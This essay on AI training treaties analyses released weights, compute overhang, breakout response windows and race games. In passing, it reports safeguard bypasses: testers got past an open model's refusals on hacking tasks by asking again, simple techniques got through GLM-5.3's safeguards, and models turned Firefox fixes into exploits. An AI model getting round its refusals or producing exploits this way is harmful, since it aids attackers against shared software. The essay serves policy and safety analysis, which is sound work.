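Letting AI become more useful before freezing it is risky, because developers can make it more useful only by taking the steps that a treaty is supposed to prevent. In Diekert's example, ten users who start at 0.4 reach a level worth keeping if they survive, but they have only a 28 percent chance of surviving.

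## Which stocks of AI capability resemble debris

The orbital argument applies to AI only if existing AI capability resembles legacy debris in the ways that matter to a treaty. Capability accumulates in at least five forms: published weights, closed models that developers sell access to, unreleased models, methods researchers have learned, and chips in data centres. Published weights come closest to debris, though unlike debris, they are useful.

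### What sets debris apart

Jain and Rao define legacy debris as debris unrelated to current satellite activity. A dead rocket stage keeps orbiting the Earth without fuel, staff or money, and it threatens every satellite in its path, regardless of who owns the satellite. Hardly anyone can profit from legacy debris, though Jain and Rao cite a legal argument for treating debris as salvage, which would make it worth collecting. Legacy debris may also make other nations' restraint more valuable, because it makes the next launch more harmful. That effect cancels out in their model as written, but it can return if damage accelerates as debris builds up.

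The table applies the same four tests to AI. The last column is about the next launch for debris and the next large training run for AI.

| Stock | Lasts without upkeep | Harms every state | Useful to its holder | Makes the next step more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy debris | Yes, for decades or more in higher orbits | Yes, if they use the same orbits | Hardly | Only if damage accelerates |
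| Released weights | Yes, but running them takes chips | Partly, since attackers choose their targets | Yes, to anyone with the chips | Probably |
| Deployed closed models | No | Less, while safeguards work | Yes, mainly to the developer | Probably, by speeding up research |
| Unreleased models | No | Only through theft, misuse or loss of control | Yes, to the developer alone | Probably, by speeding up research |
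| Algorithmic knowledge | Yes | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, because each run achieves more |
| Installed chips | No | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, because more copies can run |

### Released weights

In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, explains why releasing a model's weights can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the file and remove its safeguards. AISI's testers met little resistance when one model occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got round the refusals by asking again.

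Released weights, however, do no harm until somebody runs them on suitable hardware, whereas orbital debris can wreck a satellite without anyone operating it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at one byte per parameter, the model would fill 3 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Governments that control chips can therefore limit some of the harm from released weights, though this gets harder as capable models get smaller.

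How much AI capability has already been released depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap doesn't seem to be closing steadily. It was 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot published its weights.

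These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. For hacking skills, which bear more directly on danger, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lags by six to seven months. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

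The models that anyone can download keep getting more capable, even if they stay a steady distance behind closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag in hacking skills has broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches the closed frontier of June 2026 on three new simulated networks, although neither it nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest one.

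The biggest difference between released weights and debris is that people want the weights. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which would spread it much further than Moonshot could alone. A satellite operator gains no comparable benefit from leaving wreckage in orbit.

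The weights can also be trained further. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more post-training, the stage that refines a model after its long and expensive pre-training. Moonshot presumably had data and methods that outsiders lack, but anyone with enough chips can now attempt something similar. A state that wanted to break a training treaty could start with a model close to the frontier and skip pre-training, the part of the work that is hardest to hide.

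### Whether everyone is harmed

Software gives the best current evidence that released models can hurt everybody, because people in every country use much of the same code. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with 200 million users, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out how to attack six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

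The number of recorded software flaws has also surged. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones by 13 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in a separate count for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. It finds that attackers exploit a stable share of about 1.4 percent, or 1,363 flaws so far this year, so the number they exploit has risen roughly in line with the total. The median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

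Other counts suggest a smaller increase in attacks. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites researchers at Cisco who found that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. All of these counts show more attacks, but none shows attacks growing faster than discoveries.

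The number of flaws discovered is a poor measure of harm. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to other reasons for the surge, including the clearing of old backlogs and the first sustained scrutiny of many open-source projects. Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is usually a step towards fixing it. The surge is therefore evidence of a much greater ability to find weaknesses that everyone shares, but not that everyone has become less safe by the same amount.

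Attackers also choose their targets, whereas debris can hit any country's satellites. Greig describes a flaw in remote-access software that one group of attackers was exploiting in targeted campaigns within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. If such a group works for a government, that government gains from the flaw even though its own citizens may run the same software. Some states could therefore want dangerous models to remain in circulation, but it is hard to imagine a state wanting debris to remain in orbit unless it wants to deny orbits to its rivals.

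### Closed models

A deployed closed model is more like a working satellite than like debris. It earns money while it operates, costs money to run, and does harm mostly as a by-product. Its operator can also remove it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They were testing their own company's product against a competitor's, but whatever the exact numbers, a closed developer that finds a hole in its safeguards can fix it for every user.

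Models that never leave the laboratory have even less in common with debris. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models, so the public record is a poor guide to the size of this stock. A company could delete such a model in an afternoon. Until then, the company gets all the benefit, and the model harms others only if it is stolen, misused or gets out of control. Every nation can track debris with radar, but rivals can't see a private model, so each government has reason to suspect that the others are further ahead than they admit.

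Both kinds of closed model may still make the next training run more dangerous by helping researchers get more out of it. This effect is already large if AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, as METR estimated. But the same help also makes the next run more valuable to the company that does it.

### Knowledge and chips

Algorithmic knowledge lasts at least as long as debris. A treaty can't make people forget a better training method once it has been published, and employees who change companies can take secret ones with them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists protecting such secrets among the open problems in halting frontier AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) accepts that a cap on training compute wouldn't pause progress, because better algorithms and data would keep improving models trained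 below the cap.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives one sign of how fast knowledge accumulates. In August 2025, it reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. This is evidence about the hardware needed to run a model. The saving in training is probably smaller, because developers have improved small models partly by training them on far more text. In open-weight models, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those used at each step) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

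Prices give a rough second measure. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier that was about as good at short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, a 45-fold difference. GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6. These prices reflect profit margins as well as efficiency, and DeepSeek did worse on a longer simulated attack, so neither ratio is a clean estimate of algorithmic progress. But they show how quickly a capability can become affordable to people who could never have trained the original model.

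Chips, by contrast, need electricity and cooling, and they eventually fail or become obsolete. The stock is also very young. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing power sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. If that trend has been steady, the total ever sold has grown at the same rate, so 60 percent of it was sold within the past year and 84 percent within the past two. Governments could register, seal or dismantle chips if they agreed to, whereas nobody has a practical way to clear the small fragments in orbit. Each year of delay would leave governments with about two and a half times as much computing power to deal with, and the size of the stock also affects how quickly a state could breach the treaty.

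### Useful stocks make cheating more attractive

Chips and knowledge can make the next training run more dangerous, which is the condition that legacy debris did not meet in the model as written. But they also make that run cheaper and more rewarding, whereas debris discourages the activity that a treaty would restrain, leading operators to launch fewer satellites.

An original calculation shows why it matters whether a stock also raises the gain from cheating. Let *p* be the amount by which a state's own breach would raise the chance of catastrophe, *X* its loss if catastrophe happens, and *g* its gain from the more capable model. The state has reason to comply as long as *pX* is at least *g*. Suppose *X* is 100, *p* is 10 percent and *g* is 8. The state complies because its expected loss of 10 exceeds its gain. If a stock like debris raised *p* to 15 percent and left *g* unchanged, the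 state would have a stronger reason to comply. If a stock of chips raised *p* to 15 percent but doubled *g* to 16, the state would cheat because its gain would exceed its expected loss of 15.

The figures are only illustrative, but in general a useful stock strengthens the treaty only if it increases the danger of a breach by a larger proportion than it increases the gain. Someone who believes that a breach could cause human extinction may think this condition is easily met, since even a small rise in *p* would outweigh almost any gain. A government that expects to control AI and gain military dominance from it will reach the opposite conclusion about the same stock of chips.

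Chip owners can earn money by running existing models, so a cap on training wouldn't make their data centres worthless, and this could reduce the temptation to breach it. In Diekert's reservoir example, users who already get enough from a safe level have less reason to risk going beyond it. But a state could still switch a data centre from serving customers to training a prohibited model, and a more useful existing business would give it a better excuse for having so much hardware.

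### Why widespread danger might still help

The best argument on the other side starts from how quickly others catch up with a leader. Suppose a new closed model gives its owner an advantage until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes three months, the advantage ends then, but the matching weights stay in circulation indefinitely. A government deciding whether to allow the next training run would be weighing a brief lead against a permanent addition to a danger it shares with everyone else.

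A state with a lasting lead would give up more by signing a treaty. Finke assumes that, on existing trends, American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If open releases reduce the lead to three months, the United States has less to protect and China has less to catch up on. Released weights also give lagging states useful models, which could give more of them a reason to preserve today's level of AI. The harm doesn't have to fall equally on every state, as long as each expects to lose more from the spread of the next model than it would gain from having it first.

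This argument gives states a stronger reason to join a treaty than to comply with one. Raschka's short lag, which makes racing seem pointless, describes a race in which the followers keep training. Under a treaty they would have stopped, so a state that cheated could keep its lead until the others discovered the breach and resumed their own work. It would be unlikely to publish its weights in the meantime. The lag is therefore weak evidence of how long a secret lead would last.

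The argument also depends more on how quickly developers can copy a new model than on the stock of models already released. If all open developers stopped tomorrow, every published weight would still be available, but the next closed model could keep its lead for years. Competitors could also catch up quickly even if few dangerous weights had been released. Waiting for more dangerous releases would add to the permanent harm without necessarily shortening a future lead.

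### Defence with the same models

Unlike debris, which can't be used to clean up debris, a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations before comparable models were widely available, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. AISI regards open models' lag behind closed models as time for this kind of preparation. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was, for the moment, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

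Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix. The Firefox attacks worked because this hadn't happened. Handling the flaws is also straining the people who do it. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have begun handling less serious reports in public so that more people can help. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency response teams are strained but takes this as a sign that the system is working. Cisco's researchers expect the surge of discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

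If they are right, a pause in frontier training would be particularly valuable while defenders were still working through the backlog, because defenders could use existing models to repair old software without facing a stronger attacker every few months. Once most of the repairs were done, though, the next model would threaten software less. Successful defence therefore makes existing capability less like debris and, in the long run, weakens the incentive that was supposed to keep governments in the treaty.

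Biology may not follow the same course. Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defence can keep up with every technology, because some, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Nobody can update human immune systems overnight, as software companies can with millions of machines. A freely available model that could help people make such weapons would be the closest thing to debris in AI, because the danger would last and any state would find it hard to keep outside its borders.

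## How growing compute shortens the time to answer a breach

A treaty that capped training but not chip production would let members keep adding chips while it was in force. After two years of perfect compliance, a member that decided to cheat would have far more computing power than on the day it signed, so the others would have less time to respond.

### Whether a pause stores up a faster advance

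Compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up while rules restrict training and allows a fast advance once restraint ends. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with much more compute than before, and capabilities rise rapidly towards their old trend.

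Researchers disagree about how far AI capabilities would jump if a laboratory resumed bigger training runs. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, concludes that the result would fall somewhere between catching up with where the laboratory would have been and merely improving again at the old rate. Other technologies offer little guidance. A search for historical examples found no clear case of overhang, the rapid catch-up that might follow a pause. The nearest was land speed records, which showed only a partial catch-up that didn't last. But as a discussion of this research points out, people put very little effort into a technology while its development is stopped, whereas AI companies would go on buying chips to run the models they already had.

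Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses an economic model to estimate how quickly a developer could catch up after a pause. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. By Gan's equations, a developer that paused for the first 12 months would then need only about 11 months to finish. It would arrive about five months late rather than 12, because compute would keep growing during the pause.

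Faster progress isn't always more dangerous. In the model, some danger comes from having an AI system in use and builds up month by month. The rest comes from creating stronger systems and depends on how far capability advances. An early pause adds months with a fairly safe system and removes months with much more dangerous ones. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learned anything about safety. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it. The result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from creating stronger systems. If that danger more than doubles, catching up after a pause could make things worse, which is the concern about overhang.

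The most worrying figures concern Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would hold back software while compute kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the Plan A proposal's own estimate, each tenfold rise would make an AI-driven burst of AI research about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a burst that would otherwise have lasted a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller speed-up for the first 100-fold rise, tenfold instead of 25-fold. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on an exponent that Gan assumes and the Plan A proposal estimates by judgement.

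The harm from overhang also depends on what would have happened without a treaty. Forethought argues that if extinction was 99 percent likely anyway, a faster advance can't make things much worse. If the risk was only 10 percent because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the stored chips could create a new danger.

### Capping chips as well as training

The obvious remedy is to stop the stock of compute from growing. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Governments could add compute later if this went badly, but they would struggle to destroy hardware that had become valuable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to compute. *Systematically dismantle the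 AI compute supply chain* calls for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

Fewer chips might also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In an illustrative slowdown, AI that has a 50 percent chance of completing a month's work arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. But the model rules out a runaway advance driven by software alone, the possibility that most worries people who favour a pause.

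A cap on chips wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because the installed chips would still be there and researchers could accumulate methods that the treaty didn't allow them to use. A hidden stockpile would also be a larger share of the world's compute if everyone else had less.

Some people who want a slowdown would still let compute grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that inspectors can guard chips physically, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. Plentiful compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. But the essay accepts that a breakdown with so much compute in the world could easily be worse than no slowdown, and it cites an estimate by the author's colleague that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. That risk is large,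 and the growing stock of compute makes a breakdown more dangerous every year.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

Overhang matters even if the treaty never collapses, because it changes what a member could gain by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model to a leading country and a follower. A breakout occurs when a country secretly resumes the restricted research. The central quantity is the response window, the time a compliant country has to act after a rival's breakout begins and before it becomes decisive.

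Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The leader's progress depends on its compute and on how much its own models speed up research, an effect that grows tenfold over the period. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term, diffusion, covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Gan sets *δ* so that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The follower begins six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion.

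If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up. The gap *G* shrinks at a rate of *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the steady speed of the follower's own research and *δG* is the progress it gains through diffusion. The follower catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months, with *G* measured at the halt. If it owed about 80 percent of its progress to diffusion before the halt, catching up takes twice as long as its original lag, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months.

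Those 12 months are an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper gives judgement-based estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both countries pause, it falls only slightly further, to 27 percent. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. After a 24-month pause, the chance falls to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, but it is 79 percent if the other country also completes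 it.

During a mutual pause, neither country's capability changes, so comparing their best models would show the same gap throughout. But compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts after a year has four times the compute it would have had at the start and does research twice as fast. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two.

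### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Whether the countries can live with a shrinking window depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for survival and 4 for full strategic control, which they would split equally in an open race or under an agreement. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This produces four payoffs:

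- Both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- A country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- A country waits while its rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

As before, A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma. A country that cheats in secret comes out ahead unless its rival finds out in time and responds, whereas in Barrett's treaty a country that cheats brings on the catastrophe and suffers for it. A rival that finds out would want to restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The threat to restart is therefore credible, and a country caught cheating drops from 2.5 to 1.0.

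Monitoring decides how likely it is to be caught. Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce during a breakout, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that a breakout goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if:

3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging gives e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The countries therefore need monitoring of at least 0.383/*w* to deter a breakout, and halving the window *w* doubles that minimum.

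Each country spends 27*m* on monitoring, where *m* is the number of findings a month, and gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. It will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The treaty can stay within this limit and still produce the minimum rate of findings it needs only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Months of compliance | Response window (months) | Cost to each country of the monitoring needed | What remains of the 1.5 gain | Does the treaty hold? |
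|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 | no |

The time to answer a breach falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter each other, but the necessary monitoring would leave both worse off than racing. A treaty with a fixed detection standard would have a similar problem. Detecting a breach within ten months is soon enough at the start, but a year later the follower would catch up in less than ten months.

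Deterrence in this model is rather weak. At the start, monitoring needs to catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, so 68 percent would succeed if anyone attempted them. Even if the countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, they would catch just under half. A government that wanted to *prevent* breakouts, not just make them not worth attempting, would find this treaty alarming. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so each country still needs to expect the other to comply.

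### What moves the date

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Whether each assumption moves that date earlier or later is more useful than the date itself.

| Change to the example | Treaty holds until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
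| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | month 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never holds |

At half the monitoring cost, the end of the planned 36-month pause sets the date. From month 31.8, a breakout could not succeed before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. All these dates come well before the end of the five-year pause in Plan A.

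Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. Gan's simulations suggest that such research would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this raises the payoff of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. The extra safety inspections would be worthwhile as long as they raised the cost of monitoring by no more than 27 percent.

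Stopping compute growth altogether would go further. A secret programme would then need as long to catch up in the third year as in the first, which would remove this particular reason for the treaty to fail. Halving only the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time modestly at the start, from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9 months, so protecting algorithms may matter as much as limiting hardware.

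The result for similar rivals complicates the argument that widespread capability helps a treaty. Released weights may give a leader less reason to race by making its advantage short-lived, but a small lead also leaves little time to respond to a breach. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, too soon for a treaty at the baseline monitoring cost. At half that cost, a treaty could at least begin.

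The treaty also lasts longer if the follower has kept up by copying the leader rather than through a strong research programme of its own, because a follower that relies on copying slows down once the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's progress instead of 81, with the lag still at six months, the treaty lasts only until month 2.5. On this reasoning, China's dependence on American models and methods would make an agreement easier to sustain, but this advantage would shrink as China became more independent.

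When two countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. How long the treaty holds then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the treaty never holds. If it takes 12 months of progress, the treaty holds until month 12.4. If a country must complete the whole takeoff period, the treaty holds until month 22.8.

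The main example makes a similar but less visible assumption, that a breakout is decisive when the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. Gan acknowledges that the physical model alone doesn't support this. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead, but it then has no one to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability. The leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage before the leader recovers.

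Gan examines the leader's own breakout less closely and simply assumes the follower has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the window becomes the tighter limit and the treaty fails at month 12.4.

Other simplifications could make the date earlier or later. Gan models a single round of decisions, whereas countries that expected to renew the treaty many times would have more to lose by cheating. Gan also assumes that findings are always true and public, but false alarms or evidence that a government couldn't share would make cooperation harder. The security risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres would also make cooperation harder, and the monitoring cost leaves it out.

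### When safety research has to come first

The example assumes a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but in the simulated scenario the chance is 80 percent for a race from the start of the pause. At 80 percent, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to each country. A leader that found its rival cheating would get more than that by doing nothing, as long as catastrophe wasn't certain. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower.

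Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. With the example's other values, restarting can't be worthwhile until the risk from a race falls below 70 percent, and the true limit is lower if waiting is safer than racing. Gan finds that the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the treaty then holds until month 10.4. An agreement can therefore start to hold only after a delay and later stop holding, and in this example it holds for only about four months.

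The period in which the treaty holds ends earlier than in the main example, probably because the research that makes the threat to restart believable also makes a race safer, so a country loses less if its cheating starts one. Gan's milder scenario is consistent with this. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so much less that the treaty holds only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 5.3.

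Of the models so far, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that a training treaty can hold only after something has accumulated, but what must accumulate is safety knowledge, not dangerous capability. More dangerous AI, without more knowledge of how to control it, would make the threat to restart less believable and delay the point at which a treaty can hold. Some danger is still necessary, since governments won't fund monitoring to avoid a race they don't fear. In the model, this is the danger they expect from racing, most of which lies in systems that nobody has built yet.

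The danger of advancing could also help the treaty hold. In the main example, advancing alone carries a 20 percent risk. If a government put that risk above 34 percent, an unanswered breakout would be worth less to it than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating, so it would have no reason to cheat even if it was sure of getting away with it. If both governments saw the risk this way, the prisoners' dilemma would become a coordination game. Existing AI capability could bring this about if it convinced each government that its own next step was too dangerous.

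Gan assumes that both countries comply from the start of the pause, but doesn't explain why they would do so for the first 6.1 months, before the agreement becomes self-enforcing. They could avoid part of this problem by doing the safety research beforehand. The leader could also begin alone, since it has about a year before the follower catches up, but its lead would shrink in the meantime, which would shorten the response window.

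Both approaches depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger. In Gan's model, a year of research at the ordinary level cuts the danger of every later AI model by nearly two-thirds. Gan derives this rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a good regulatory regime could lower the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent, and notes in the companion paper that nobody has measured the rate. If it is much lower, the threat to restart would take longer to become credible while growing compute kept shortening the time to respond, and the agreement might never begin.

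## Whether dangerous capability makes governments choose restraint

Dangerous AI could sustain a treaty by making each government too afraid to take the next step alone. It could also gradually lead governments to regulate the AI sold in their own markets, leaving less for a treaty to do, as Jain and Rao hoped would happen with satellites. There are signs of both in 2026, but they are stronger among AI companies, American states and the EU than in the two governments whose restraint matters most.

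### When fear outweighs the prize

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. By superintelligence they mean AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant work. Four quantities drive the result:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
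- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a *C* of 4 means a disaster four times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides who wins.

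Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built, while a state that pauses takes no such risk but moves more slowly. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of extinction in such surveys are often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

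Let *s* be the chance that a state's own system would be safe, and *r* the chance that its rival's would be. The state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/*σ*). When *σ* is 0.1, an evenly matched state's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 82 percent. The payoffs below follow from the formula for two equal states, with *W* set to 1.

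| Cost of losing control | Both pause | One races, one pauses | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 each | racer 0.57, pauser 0.06 | 0.28 each |
| 4 | 0.50 each | racer 0.20, pauser −0.31 | −0.18 each |
| 10 | 0.50 each | racer −0.53, pauser −1.04 | −1.08 each |

When the cost is 1, the states are in a prisoners' dilemma and both race, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When it is 4, they are in a coordination game, called Trust. When it is 10, each prefers to pause even if the other races, which is called Safe Harmony. The fourth outcome, Subversion, arises only in an unequal contest, where the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

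The next table shows how the stable outcomes change with the size of the lead.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 70% | *C* below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 90% | *C* below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |
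| Nearly 100% | never | never | *C* below 4.2 | above 4.2 |

Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly equal, because the temptation to cut corners is strongest then. Their formulas only partly support this. Between equals, racing remains stable until the cost reaches 8.9, much higher than when one state is well ahead. But equals can also sustain a mutual pause at a cost of 1.6, lower than unequal states can. So each side's expectations of the other matter most when the states are nearly equal, and a treaty can change those expectations. However, the model has only one round, so it leaves out the problem Gan's near-equal rivals faced, which was having too little time to respond to a breach.

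Visible progress in AI may persuade governments that losing control would be terrible, which raises *C*, but it also persuades them that superintelligence is possible, which lowers *σ*. With *σ* at 0.2, two equal states are certain to pause once *C* exceeds 2.2. If progress then lowers *σ* to 0.1, *C* has to exceed 8.9, so *C* could triple and a government could still be more inclined to race than before.

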